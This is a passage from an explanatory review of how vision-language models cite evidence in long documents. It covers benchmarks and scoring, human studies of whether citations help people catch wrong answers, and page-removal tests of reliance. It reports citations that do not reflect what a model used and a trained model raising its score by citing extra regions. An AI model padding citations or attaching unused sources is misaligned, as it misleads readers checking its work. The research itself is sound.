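The model receives images of the pages and must mark its evidence with bounding boxes, which is stricter than requiring it to name a page. Each box consists of a page number and the coordinates of a rectangle, which should enclose a complete paragraph, table, figure or note.

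Ma and colleagues built the test automatically. Language-model agents searched each document for related facts and collected them into an "evidence package", from which a model wrote a question and an answer. Ma and colleagues then checked that a model could answer each question from the package alone, and threw out any question that Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, could answer without a document.

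They then masked the elements in the package one at a time and labelled an element as crucial evidence if a strong model could no longer answer correctly without it. They discarded questions for which no single element was crucial. Experts who reviewed 200 of the resulting items gave the evidence an average of 4.91 out of 5.

Crucial evidence is what another model needed when it had the rest of the package, which may not be what the tested model used. Which pages count as crucial also depends on whether the package repeats a figure. Suppose the package for the company report contained the figures from pages 4, 17 and 31. Pages 17 and 31 both give the $48 million, so masking either one would leave the figure on the other, and only page 4 would count as crucial. If the package contained only pages 4 and 17, both would count as crucial, even though page 31 could replace page 17.

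The main score, Strict Attributed Accuracy or SAA, is the percentage of questions that meet this condition:

*answer score ≥ 4 and (relevance score ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6)*

A language model scores both the answer and relevance from 0 to 5, where relevance means how well the cited regions support the answer. Recall is the share of crucial elements that the evaluated model's boxes match. A box matches an element if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover together. The passing threshold for recall is 0.6, so when there are two crucial elements, the evaluated model must match both.

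The relevance score allows for evidence on pages outside the list. If the list contained pages 4 and 17 and a model cited the figures on pages 4 and 31, recall would be 0.5, but the judge could still find the evidence good enough. The recall condition can also accept insufficient evidence. If page 4 were the only crucial page, a correct answer that cited page 4 alone would pass, even though that page cannot support "20%".

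Of the 20 models that Ma and colleagues tested, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview had the highest SAA, at 76.0. GPT-5.4 had a higher answer score but an SAA of only 59.0. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 22.5. These results date from the first half of 2026, and newer models may do better.

| Model | SAA | Answer score | Crucial pages cited (%) | Crucial elements matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
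| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 76.0 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 65.4 | 84.5 | 91.8 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 31.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 47.0 | 82.2 | 90.3 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 22.5 | 72.3 | 57.8 | 11.3 |

Ma and colleagues call a correct answer with wrong evidence an "attribution hallucination", and they point to the gap between the answer score and SAA as a sign of it. The size of that gap is not the share of correct answers with bad citations, because the two scores use different units. GPT-5.4's answer score of 87.1 is an average mark converted to a scale of 100, while its SAA of 59.0 is the percentage of questions passed. If every answer scored exactly 4 out of 5, the answer score would be 80 even though every answer had passed.

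For page citations, the share of crucial pages cited is a more useful measure than the share of crucial elements matched. Gemini-2.5-Pro cited 90.3% of the crucial pages but matched only 27.4% of the crucial elements. A product that showed only Gemini's page numbers would usually send readers to the right pages, but readers would have to find the evidence on those pages themselves. None of the open models cited more than about 61% of the crucial pages.

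Ma and colleagues also checked whether models were failing only because they drew boxes badly, by sorting every failed question into four groups. Imprecise boxes around the right element accounted for only 1.0% to 5.0% of failures, depending on the model. Citations of the wrong page or the wrong element made up 34.8% to 51.7%, and the rest were wrong answers. But the wrong-page group also included answers with no box at all, so some of those cases may have been failures to follow the format.

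Image quality accounts for some of the difference between open and commercial models. Ma and colleagues shrank the pages for most open models to fit the models' limits, while GPT-5.4 received them at full resolution. When they halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8, but its SAA fell from 22.5 to 11.8. So a model may still be able to answer from a lower-resolution page when it can no longer mark where the answer appears.

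The judge was Qwen3-VL-235B, which was also one of the models tested. On a sample of 200 questions, its average scores differed from those of human experts by at most 0.16 points out of 5. However, SAA depends on whether each answer reaches 4, and the judge and the experts could disagree about many individual answers even with similar averages. The judge was also instructed to take marks off for untidy crops, so a low relevance score doesn't always indicate a lack of support.

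### How much of the failure comes from coordinates

Language models learn mostly from text, and coordinates such as "x1=536, y1=65" are an unusual way for them to indicate where they found something. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, tested whether this format understated the models' ability to locate evidence. They reran part of CiteVQA in July 2026 with six open models, using 719 questions about single documents.

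Of CiteVQA's original 987 single-document questions, 268 had to be dropped. No valid PDF could be obtained for 117 of these. For another 131, the annotated text was not where the annotation placed it, so some of CiteVQA's labels no longer match the available documents.

Each model answered the questions twice, once giving coordinates for its evidence, as in the original test, and once quoting the evidence in words. A separate program divided every page into blocks, such as paragraphs and tables. A search model then compared each quotation with images of all the blocks in the document and chose the closest match. The page and position of that block became the citation. Liu and colleagues ignored any page numbers the answering models gave because these were unreliable.

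The models matched at most 8.1% of the crucial elements with coordinates and between 25.9% and 46.9% with quotations. Liu and colleagues also calculated the share of correct answers that failed SAA, which the gap in CiteVQA's scores doesn't provide. This share fell from between 82% and 97% with coordinates to between 39% and 65% with quotations. It fell by about half or slightly more for five of the six models and by a quarter for Qwen3.5-9B.

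For these open models, about half of the measured failure disappeared when they no longer had to write coordinates. Part of that improvement came from the search program that the new method added, rather than from knowledge the models had been unable to express. Liu and colleagues also tested the search without the quotations. For Qwen3.5-27B, coordinates found 7.8% of the crucial elements and quotations found 44.5%. Searching with the question alone found 25.8%, and searching with the question and the model's answer found 40.5%. For three of the six models, searching with the question and answer worked better than searching with the quotations.

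Liu and colleagues interpret the answer as another expression of the model's information about where the evidence is. A simpler explanation is that a correct answer shares words and numbers with the evidence, so a search can find the evidence whether or not the model had located it. Searching with the quotations did find some evidence that searching with the question and answer missed.

When Liu and colleagues moved each box to the best-fitting block on the page the model had named, the models still matched only 5.0% to 23.5% of the crucial elements. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that imprecise boxes are a minor problem. Many boxes were in the wrong place, and others were missing. Qwen3-VL-30B gave a readable box in only 33.1% of its responses, and often described the location by page number, section title or table name instead. A person could have followed those directions, but the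 scoring counted them as failures.

The gain from using quotations instead of coordinates was less consistent for pages than for elements. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right page for 30.7% of the crucial elements when it used coordinates and 63.2% when it used quotations. Qwen3.5-27B improved from 45.5% to 56.1%. Qwen3.5-9B did not improve, partly because only about half of its responses included a usable quotation.

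Liu and colleagues did not rerun any commercial models. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview's results show that a model can learn to give coordinates fairly well, so the coordinate format probably explains less of Gemini's failures. The format could explain more of GPT-5.4's failures, since GPT-5.4 cited 83.4% of the crucial pages but matched only 31.0% of the crucial elements.

Quotations have drawbacks too. The search returns a block for every quotation, so even an invented one appears to have a genuine source. Only 15% to 40% of the quotations appeared word for word in a single block, though some of the others were accurate but ran across two blocks. Quotations also worked poorly for figures, because a model can quote a chart's caption but not its lines and bars.

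Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B to quote better evidence, using scores from a judge as the reward. Its SAA rose from 22.4 to 33.8, and the share of crucial elements it matched rose from 39.9% to 51.3%. But it cited 4.6 regions per answer instead of 2.1, and precision fell from 37.6% to 26.5%. When Liu and colleagues cut its citations back to the earlier number, it matched fewer crucial elements than before training. SAA has no direct penalty for extra citations, so a model can raise its score by citing more regions, which leaves readers more to check. An independent judge still rated the trained model's evidence as more relevant overall, so the extra regions weren't all padding.

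### Removing the ambiguous questions

Another way to handle repeated evidence is to exclude questions that have it. For *DocAttriBench*, De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) assembled 295,554 questions and answers about single page images from existing collections. They labelled the evidence by masking, as Ma and colleagues did, but measured a change in probability instead of waiting for a wrong answer.

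Their measure uses perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to a text. For each element on the page, they calculated:

*score = log(perplexity of the answer with the element masked) − log(perplexity with the whole page visible)*

A high score means the answer became less probable when the element was masked. De Grandis and colleagues took the highest-scoring element as the evidence if it scored at least 0.1, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity of about 10%. They also removed questions for which the second-best element scored within 0.1 of the best. If a table and a sentence on the same page both gave the $48 million, masking either one would change the answer's probability little, and the question would probably be removed.

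This makes the labels cleaner. When people checked samples, they agreed with the chosen element more than 95% of the time for some of the source collections. The test is also easier than reading a real report, because the right page is already given and the evidence appears in one place. General-purpose models still did badly. The best, Qwen3-VL-32B, gave a correct answer with a correct box for 25.4% of questions on average, and none of the other fourteen exceeded 9.4%. The models had to give coordinates, so these results probably understate how well they could do with quotations.

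De Grandis and colleagues tested how far the evidence one model needs is also needed by another. They had chosen the evidence labels using Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Masking the labelled element made the answer less probable in 98.8% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 88.9% for InternVL2.5, a model from a different family. The labels therefore apply quite well to another model when there is only one clear source. They might apply less well when a document has several, because different models could use different sources.

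### Perfect scores and reliance

A model with a perfect score on these benchmarks could still have given an answer from memory, such as the 20% recalled from a news article. CiteVQA reduces this risk a little by removing questions that Qwen3-VL-235B could answer without the document. But other models may be able to answer some of the remaining questions without it, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of their public PDFs may have been in the models' training data.

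Still, a citation's support for an answer can be weak evidence of how the system produced that answer. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT answered questions without any passages, and a search program then attached the closest passage to each statement. The answers were nearly as correct as when ChatGPT had read the passages (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%. Part of the fall must come from attaching only one passage to each statement. More than a quarter of the statements still had full support from a passage that ChatGPT had not received.

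Ma and colleagues found that answers tended to be more accurate when the evidence was better, and suggest that finding the evidence precisely may help a model answer. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Question difficulty could also explain this pattern, because a model is more likely to answer an easy question correctly and to cite the right evidence for it.

A bad score can also mislead readers about what the model used. One CiteVQA question asks for the hourly rates of two jobs in each of five optional contract years. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly but put its citation box around a different pricing table, where the first rate was $145 instead of $170. It very probably read the right table and then cited the wrong one, since it could hardly have guessed ten numbers.

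Liu and colleagues' comparisons show most clearly that the score can change while what the model relied on stays the same. In the quotation test, Qwen3.5-27B's answers were fixed, and the search program looked for evidence for them in three ways. It found 25.8% of the crucial elements when it searched with the question, 40.5% with the question and answer, and 44.5% with the quotations.

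## Whether citations help people catch wrong answers

Even a citation that scores well on every benchmark doesn't help readers catch a wrong answer if they never open the cited page. Readers who do open it may still read it too quickly to notice a mistake.

Experiments with people measure up to four things: how long checking takes, how often people accept right answers, how often they reject wrong ones, and how much they trust the system. An aid can improve some of these and worsen others. If an aid led people to accept every answer, they would check quickly and judge every right answer correctly, but they would catch no errors. Their overall accuracy would still be 95% if 95% of the answers were right, so studies need to report accuracy on wrong answers separately. Many of the researchers use "reliance" to mean a person's acceptance of an AI's answer, not the model's use of a page.

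### Quicker checks and missed errors

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing citations in document work. They had 162 people in the United States each check 15 AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers filled in fields such as a study's location and main finding. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong by telling a model to write plausible but incorrect versions.

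One group of 54 people checked the answers against a PDF of the full article. Another saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, which is similar to how a system that cites after answering might choose them. The last group saw an explanation from a language model instructed to justify the answer.

| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
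|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PDF | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 91% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 84% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 98% | about 41% |

The last two columns are estimates. Irons and colleagues plot accuracy on wrong answers without printing the numbers, but their averages imply them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong:

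*share of wrong answers rejected = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6*

People given the explanation missed far more errors than people given the PDF or the paragraphs, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups. They also trusted the AI that wrote the answers more, rating it 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the PDF group and 4.3 in the paragraphs group. They did not rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the other groups rated the PDF or the paragraphs.

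The three paragraphs saved about 13 seconds per answer without a significant loss of accuracy. But people rejected right answers more often with the paragraphs than with the PDF, mainly when the answers were lists or summaries that drew on several parts of the article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected an answer when the paragraphs weren't enough to confirm it. A reader who saw page 17 without page 4 might reject "20%" for the same reason.

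The invented errors were probably easier to catch than many real ones. In one wrong answer, a Scottish study took place in Alberta, Canada, which no paragraph in the article could have supported. But a model that confused this year's spending with last year's would give a number that is in the report, and a search would find it. The articles were also short, so a few retrieved paragraphs might save much more time in a 300-page document.

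The times cover only correct judgements, which leaves out anyone who accepted a wrong answer in a hurry. *HANSEL* (2026) tests a system that shows people evidence for the answers of web-browsing agents. It reports faster checking, but its times also cover only trials in which people reached the correct answer.

Highlighting produced a clearer trade-off. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) introduced Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which a model marks key facts in the question and the places in its step-by-step answer that use them. In the study, 63 students judged answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with a limit of two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

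With highlights, the average time fell from 62.38 to 47.26 seconds. Students accepted 84.48% of right answers, up from 78.82%, but caught 54.83% of wrong answers, down from 72.21%. Results varied a great deal between students, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the model is wrong. On these figures, highlights raise overall accuracy as long as fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. If 100 answers in 1,000 were wrong and people behaved as they did in the experiment, overall accuracy would rise from about 78% to 81%, but people would accept 45 wrong answers instead of 28. A company that measured only accuracy and time would see both improve and miss the increase in accepted wrong answers.

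Page citations could mislead people in a similar way, although the highlights point to facts in the question rather than to pages of a document. For example, the model might wrongly answer 25% and highlight "$40 million" and "$48 million", which are both genuine figures. Someone who confirms them may feel that the check is finished and never do the division.

Showing people evidence doesn't always help them check wrong answers faster, either. *PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that highlights evidence on web pages. The extension reduced average checking time from 73 to 67 seconds, but the time for wrong answers hardly changed, at 76 and 77 seconds. Slobodkin and colleagues found that annotators judged short citations faster than long ones, but they did not test whether the annotators caught wrong answers.

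### Whether people open the source

Irons and colleagues excluded participants who did not seem to have opened the evidence, so their results apply only to people who look at the evidence when checking an answer. Outside such experiments, most people may not open it.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports the lowest click rate. It uses browsing records from 900 American adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025, they made 68,879 Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, people clicked a link inside it on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

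The 1% click rate may be slightly too low. Pew Research Center collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, when some of the summaries had probably changed, and recorded at most three links from each. Clicking would probably still be uncommon after correcting for this.

In both web search and document work, readers see a fluent answer first and have to make an extra effort to see the evidence. The differences between the two mostly make checking more likely with documents. Someone who searches the web may want only a rough answer, while a lawyer or an analyst may have to vouch for what a contract or an annual report contains. A link in a web summary leads to a whole page on another site, but a document tool can show the cited page beside the answer. People reading a contract at work therefore probably check more than 1% of citations. None of these studies recorded people working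 on their own long documents, so they don't provide an estimate of the actual rate.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found more checking, but they used a looser measure. They recorded whether participants moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address, which reveals much less than the page itself. The 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in its answers from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one or five. For some participants the citations were the top web search results for the answer, and for others they were random links from earlier participants' questions. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%).

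Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In Ding and colleagues' regression, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones added only about 0.13, an increase small enough to be due to chance. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. These results only weakly support Ding and colleagues' conclusion that even random citations raised trust.

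People who checked citations also gave lower ratings. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check, and this study design can't distinguish between these explanations. Ding and colleagues also didn't record whether the answers were right, so higher trust in some of them could have been justified.

In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), people opened at least one source for 25.8% of the answers that included sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened one every time they could. The same researchers also watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. These people checked sources in 30 of the 47 cases where sources were available, though being watched probably made them more careful.

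Changing the display can make sources easier to see without getting people to read them. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, had 372 people write a short essay on a policy question with help from a chatbot. The researchers compared four displays:

- a list of sources behind a button
- a card that appeared when the mouse was over a citation
- a list at the end of each response
- a sidebar with each source next to the text that cited it

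People with the sidebar hovered over source cards 33 times on average, compared with 5 times for those with the hidden list. But with all four displays, people opened the full source less than once per exchange with the chatbot. Those with the hover cards spent an average of 23 seconds reading full sources during the whole task, while those with the hidden list spent 69 seconds.

He and Liu found no significant difference in trust between people who saw citations in a sidebar and people who had them in a hidden list. The sidebar group's essays scored higher for critical thinking than the other group's when the chatbot's responses included many citations, but lower when they included few. A language model scored the essays, and He and Liu did not plant any errors, so the study does not show whether a sidebar would help someone notice a wrong number.

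### What people gain by looking

In a preregistered study, Kim and colleagues measured whether sources help people reject wrong answers. Each participant answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate web pages, even when Theta's answer was wrong.

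| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 58 seconds |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 79 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 64 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 82 seconds |

In Kim and colleagues' study, sources improved participants' accuracy on both right and wrong answers. Participants also took longer with sources, whereas highlights saved time in Irons and colleagues' study. The two studies made different comparisons. Irons and colleagues' participants had to look for evidence with or without highlights, and the highlighted paragraphs shortened the search. Kim and colleagues' participants had nothing to check without sources, so adding them created extra work.

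People caught few of the wrong answers partly because the questions were hard. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, and the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. People who knew something about the subject would probably have caught more errors, even without sources.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but opened none, and 19.5% when there were no sources. People who opened a source also spent about twice as long on each question as those who left the sources closed. Kim and colleagues did not assign people to open sources, so the ones who did may have been more careful to begin with.

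Even so, 63% of the people who opened a source accepted the wrong answer. This may be partly because of how much they had to read, since each link led to a whole web page without marking the relevant sentence. A page citation in a long document has the same weakness if the page contains a sixty-row table.

Showing people less text can help, as long as they can ask for more. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compared two ways of giving people evidence for or against a claim. In one, a language model ranked sentences by usefulness, and people read down the list until they could decide. In the other, the model selected a fixed set of sentences. With the ranking, people read an average of 2.48 sentences and verified 94% of claims successfully. With the fixed sets, they read an average of 3.85 sentences and succeeded 74% of the time, apparently because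 the sets often left out something they needed.

This suggests that a page citation should open the document at the sentence that matters most and keep the rest available. A reader of the company report could start with the $48 million in the table on page 17, then go to page 4 for last year's figure, and look further only if something seemed wrong. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people judged lists and summaries most accurately when they had the PDF, which is another reason to keep the whole document available.

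### When the aid argues for the answer

Irons and colleagues' explanations and retrieved paragraphs both made checking faster, but they had opposite effects on what people accepted. Irons and colleagues attribute this difference to the kind of help people received. With the paragraphs, people got relevant material and judged the answer themselves, while with the explanation they got a recommended judgement. Participants were also told that the explanation was a check by "a different AI", which may have strengthened the effect. The model had actually been told to justify each answer, though for some wrong answers it explained the error instead.

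In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations similarly made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Explanations that contradicted themselves were an exception. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that work out to about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. An explanation can therefore help a careful reader if it includes the figures needed to refute it.

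Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what happens when experts have to look at the evidence cited for an answer. They gave each of 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from a retrieval system called CORA, along with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could change their own answers.

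The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their mistakes and abandoned 23 right answers. Part of the gain could have come from thinking about each question twice, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the passages supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. When the physician had been wrong and CORA was right, physicians took CORA's answer in 93 of the 121 cases where they saw support for it, compared with 17 of the 50 where they saw none.

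Chanda and colleagues plausibly warn that citations can make a wrong answer look well founded, but their results cannot show that the citations caused physicians to accept CORA's wrong answers. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already believed it might have read the passages more generously. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, and 23 cases are too few for a precise estimate. Still, every physician had to consider the cited text before making a final decision, so getting people to open the source does not guarantee that they will catch an error.

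People may catch more wrong answers if they also see evidence against them. *eTracer* (2026) tested this with 30 people, who decided which sentences of an AI's response were fit to use. People shown only supporting evidence were no better at rejecting bad sentences than they were with the plain document. When they also saw contradicting evidence, they judged both good and bad sentences more accurately but took somewhat longer.

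Most page citations resemble the display that showed only supporting evidence. A reader who opens pages 4 and 17 of the company report will confirm the 20%. Checking those pages more carefully will make the reader more confident in that answer, even though the restated figure on page 38 contradicts it.

### Whether reliance matters once the page supports the answer

In all these experiments, people judged the answer and the evidence without knowing what the model had used, though some thought they knew. In Kim and colleagues' interviews, one participant with technical knowledge of language models said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation", because the citation implied that the information came from that source. Others with technical knowledge rejected the idea that ChatGPT could explain how it reached its answers.

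Such a user may lose little by being mistaken. If pages 4 and 17 support the 20%, a reader who opens both and does the division has verified it, even if the model recalled the number from a news article. Similarly, an accountant who remembers a figure and then looks up the page has still given a colleague a good citation. Rashkin and colleagues' standard of attribution also does not depend on how a system arrived at its statement.

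A reader with the document can check whether a cited page supports the answer, but has almost no way to check whether the model relied on that page. Kim and colleagues stress that even a model's developers find it extremely hard to judge whether an explanation is true to the model's process. Participants in these experiments were never told which pages the model had relied on, so the results provide no evidence that this information would help anyone catch mistakes.

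The argument works for a claim that someone has fully checked, but it is weaker for claims that nobody has checked. Suppose the model fills in a table of 50 figures from the company report, each with a page number, and an analyst checks five and finds them all correct. If the model read each figure from the page it cited, those five give the analyst some reason to trust the other 45. But if it recalled the well-known figures and added page numbers afterwards, they give little reason to trust the obscure ones. An analyst is likely to check revenue and profit first, which are also the figures that news articles are most likely to have repeated.

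Someone who thinks support is enough can answer that the analyst should choose the five figures at random. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the share of errors in the table, however the model produced it. But five is a very small sample. If ten of the 50 figures were wrong, it would miss all of them about 31% of the time. The estimate also applies only to that table. The model might do much worse on the accounts of a private firm that no newspaper had covered, and knowing whether it had relied on the pages would help the analyst anticipate that.

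A reader who checks only the cited pages can miss an uncited page that contradicts the answer. Pages 4 and 17 support 20%, but the question was about the whole report, and page 38 changes the answer. If the model generated 20% from memory and then selected pages that matched it, it would have left out page 38. The support on the cited pages would then be poor evidence that the rest of the report agrees.

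But this problem would remain even if the model relied on the pages it cited, because a model that relied on pages 4 and 17 could still have missed page 38. The reader needs a search for evidence against the answer, which a system could run without anyone knowing how the model reached that answer.

Whether a model relied on the pages it cites may also matter when people use citations to predict which answers are wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians rating it found a supporting passage, and on 65.8% of the others. A hospital could use that difference to decide which answers need a second opinion without knowing what CORA had relied on, as long as the pattern continued.

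Whether the pattern holds elsewhere depends partly on its cause. If a model reads its answers from the pages it cites, a missing or irrelevant citation may mean that it failed to find the evidence. If it answers from memory and a separate search attaches the pages, a weak citation may only mean that the search failed, and a wrong answer may come with a convincing page. If a developer uses weak citations to flag possible wrong answers and tests this on the reports of famous companies, where the model's memory and the document usually agree, the results may not apply to the accounts of a private firm.

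## Removing pages to see whether the answer depends on them

A reader cannot tell from a page whether the model relied on it. Someone who can run the model again can do a removal test, which means deleting the page and checking whether the answer changes. If the model still reports capital spending of $48 million without page 17, it did not need page 17. But long documents often give the same fact in several places, so the model may have used page 17 the first time and taken the figure from another page once page 17 was gone.

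### Necessity and sufficiency

The simplest removal test counts how many answers change. A finer version uses the log-probability of a statement, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that statement. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and lower numbers mean that the statement is less likely. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use it to define two measures:

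*necessity = log-probability with the whole document − log-probability without the cited text*

*sufficiency = log-probability with only the cited text − log-probability with the whole document*

High necessity means the statement becomes much less likely when the cited text is removed. Sufficiency near zero means the model does about as well with the cited text alone as with the whole document. Strongly negative sufficiency means the citation leaves out text the statement depends on.

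Pages 17 and 31 of the company report both support the statement "capital spending was $48 million". Suppose a model gave it these log-probabilities:

| What the model can read | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The whole report | −0.2 | 82% |
| The report without page 17 | −0.3 | 74% |
| The report without page 31 | −0.3 | 74% |
| The report without either page | −4.0 | 2% |
| Page 17 alone | −0.25 | 78% |

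If the model cites page 17, the necessity of that citation is −0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.1, and its sufficiency is −0.25 − (−0.2) = −0.05. So page 17 is enough by itself, but removing it makes little difference. The necessity of page 31 is also 0.1. Someone who deleted one page at a time (leave-one-out) would find no page that mattered much and might conclude that the model had recalled the figure from memory. Deleting both pages lowers the log-probability by 3.8, which shows that the statement depends on the report.

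None of these numbers shows which page the model used when it had both. The −0.3 without page 17 measures how well the model can use page 31 when page 17 is missing, but the model may not have used page 31 when both were present. If the two deletions had unequal effects, one page might simply be harder to read than the other. Sufficiency doesn't show which page the model used either, because a model that could have taken the figure from page 17 may still have taken it from page 31.

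A model that had learned the figure from news coverage would also assign the statement a high log-probability when given page 17 alone, but it would do the same when given an unrelated page or no document. The log-probability would stay high after both pages were removed. That result would not rule out that the model used the figure in the report when the pages were present, because removing them leaves the memorized figure available.

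### How often documents repeat a fact

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common such copies are in MMLongBench-Doc. They split each answer into the facts it required and searched the whole document for every place that was enough by itself to establish each fact. A copy had to give the same value for the same thing, so "about a third" did not count as a copy of 33%.

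In the main sample, 30 of 154 questions (19.5%) had at least one copy outside the evidence the benchmark's annotators had marked. Claude labelled the questions, and two people independently checked 30 of those from MMLongBench-Doc. They confirmed all 15 that Claude had labelled as having copies, but both found copies in two of the 15 it had labelled as having none. Correcting for these misses would raise the estimate to 30–33%, though 15 questions are too few for a precise correction.

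One question is about how many voters thought mudslinging in election campaigns had got worse. The marked evidence is a chart on page 7 that gives 92%. The text on page 7 repeats the number, and so do a chart and a sentence on page 34. Often, the copy is a sentence that restates a number from a chart or table.

Repetition is most common in financial reports, because the same figure can appear in several statements and again in a summary. When Yuan and colleagues combined their main sample with an earlier, smaller one, 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had a copy of the answer elsewhere in the document, compared with one of 24 about tutorials and workshops. The duplicated $48 million in the invented company report is therefore not unusual.

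Copies also distort scores that compare citations with a list of marked quotations. Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 systems on MMDocRAG, a benchmark in which models choose supporting quotations from 15 candidates. They gave credit for citing a copy in place of a marked quotation. Among the 65 stronger systems, this change reversed the order of 11.4% of pairs. One version of Qwen2.5-14B rose from 20th to 4th place, largely because it tended to cite one sufficient quotation while other systems cited several copies.

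Benchmarks that use masking to find the evidence can contain fewer repeated facts than real documents do. De Grandis and colleagues filtered out ambiguous questions when they built *DocAttriBench*. Of the single-page MMLongBench-Doc questions that Yuan and colleagues annotated, *DocAttriBench* contains 68% of those without repeated facts but only 37% of those with them. CiteVQA's labels also come from masking, but no one has yet checked them for this problem.

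### Removing every copy

Yuan and colleagues then tested what models do when a copy of the evidence remains. They gave each model six pages of a document, including the marked evidence and any copies on other pages. In one condition they covered only the lines with the marked evidence with grey boxes, and in another they also covered every copy they knew of. For a model that reads only text, they replaced the lines with the word "masked".

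The table covers questions that had a copy and that the model answered correctly before any masking.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with marked evidence masked | Still correct with every known copy masked | Wrong only when every copy was masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% |
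| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, 25 of the 29 answers stayed correct when the researchers masked the marked evidence, but 16 of those 25 became wrong when they also masked every copy. Masking only the marked evidence would have wrongly suggested that the model did not need the document for most of its answers. On questions without copies, only 15.7% of this model's correct answers stayed correct after the marked evidence was masked.

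The samples are small, but the pattern appears in all four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model from 2026. Yuan and colleagues ran it in October at low reasoning effort. They could only count changed answers, a cruder measure than log-probability. A fall from 82% to 74%, as in the company report, would usually leave the answer unchanged.

The masking did not always remove the fact, so we cannot conclude that GPT-6.1 Sol answered from memory in the 53.1% of cases where its answer survived every mask. After masking, GPT-6.1 Sol still correctly answered 19 of the questions without copies, although it could not answer them without the document. In 14 of those 19, the fact was still on the pages, but the text search had missed it. This model and InternVL3-8B therefore failed a check that the researchers had set in advance for whether the masks worked. Leftover copies make answers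 survive, so they probably also make the effect of masking every copy look smaller than it is.

A developer who wants to run this test on a new document has to find the copies first. Masking every line that contains the key number is simple, but it also hides unrelated text, since "48" might be a page number or a count of employees. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, only about 27% of the extra blocks masked this way were copies. They did better by having a vision-language model check whether each candidate block stated the same fact. This cut survival from 76–86% to 32–38% for the three open models, which was 78% of the drop from masking every annotated copy. But the detector found only about half of the pages with copies when it had to search whole documents.

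Yuan and colleagues stress that masking every copy of a fact cannot show which copy the model used. If the $48 million disappears from the answer only when pages 17 and 31 are both masked, the model depends on the figure being somewhere in the report, but page 17 might not be the page it used, even if the answer cites it.

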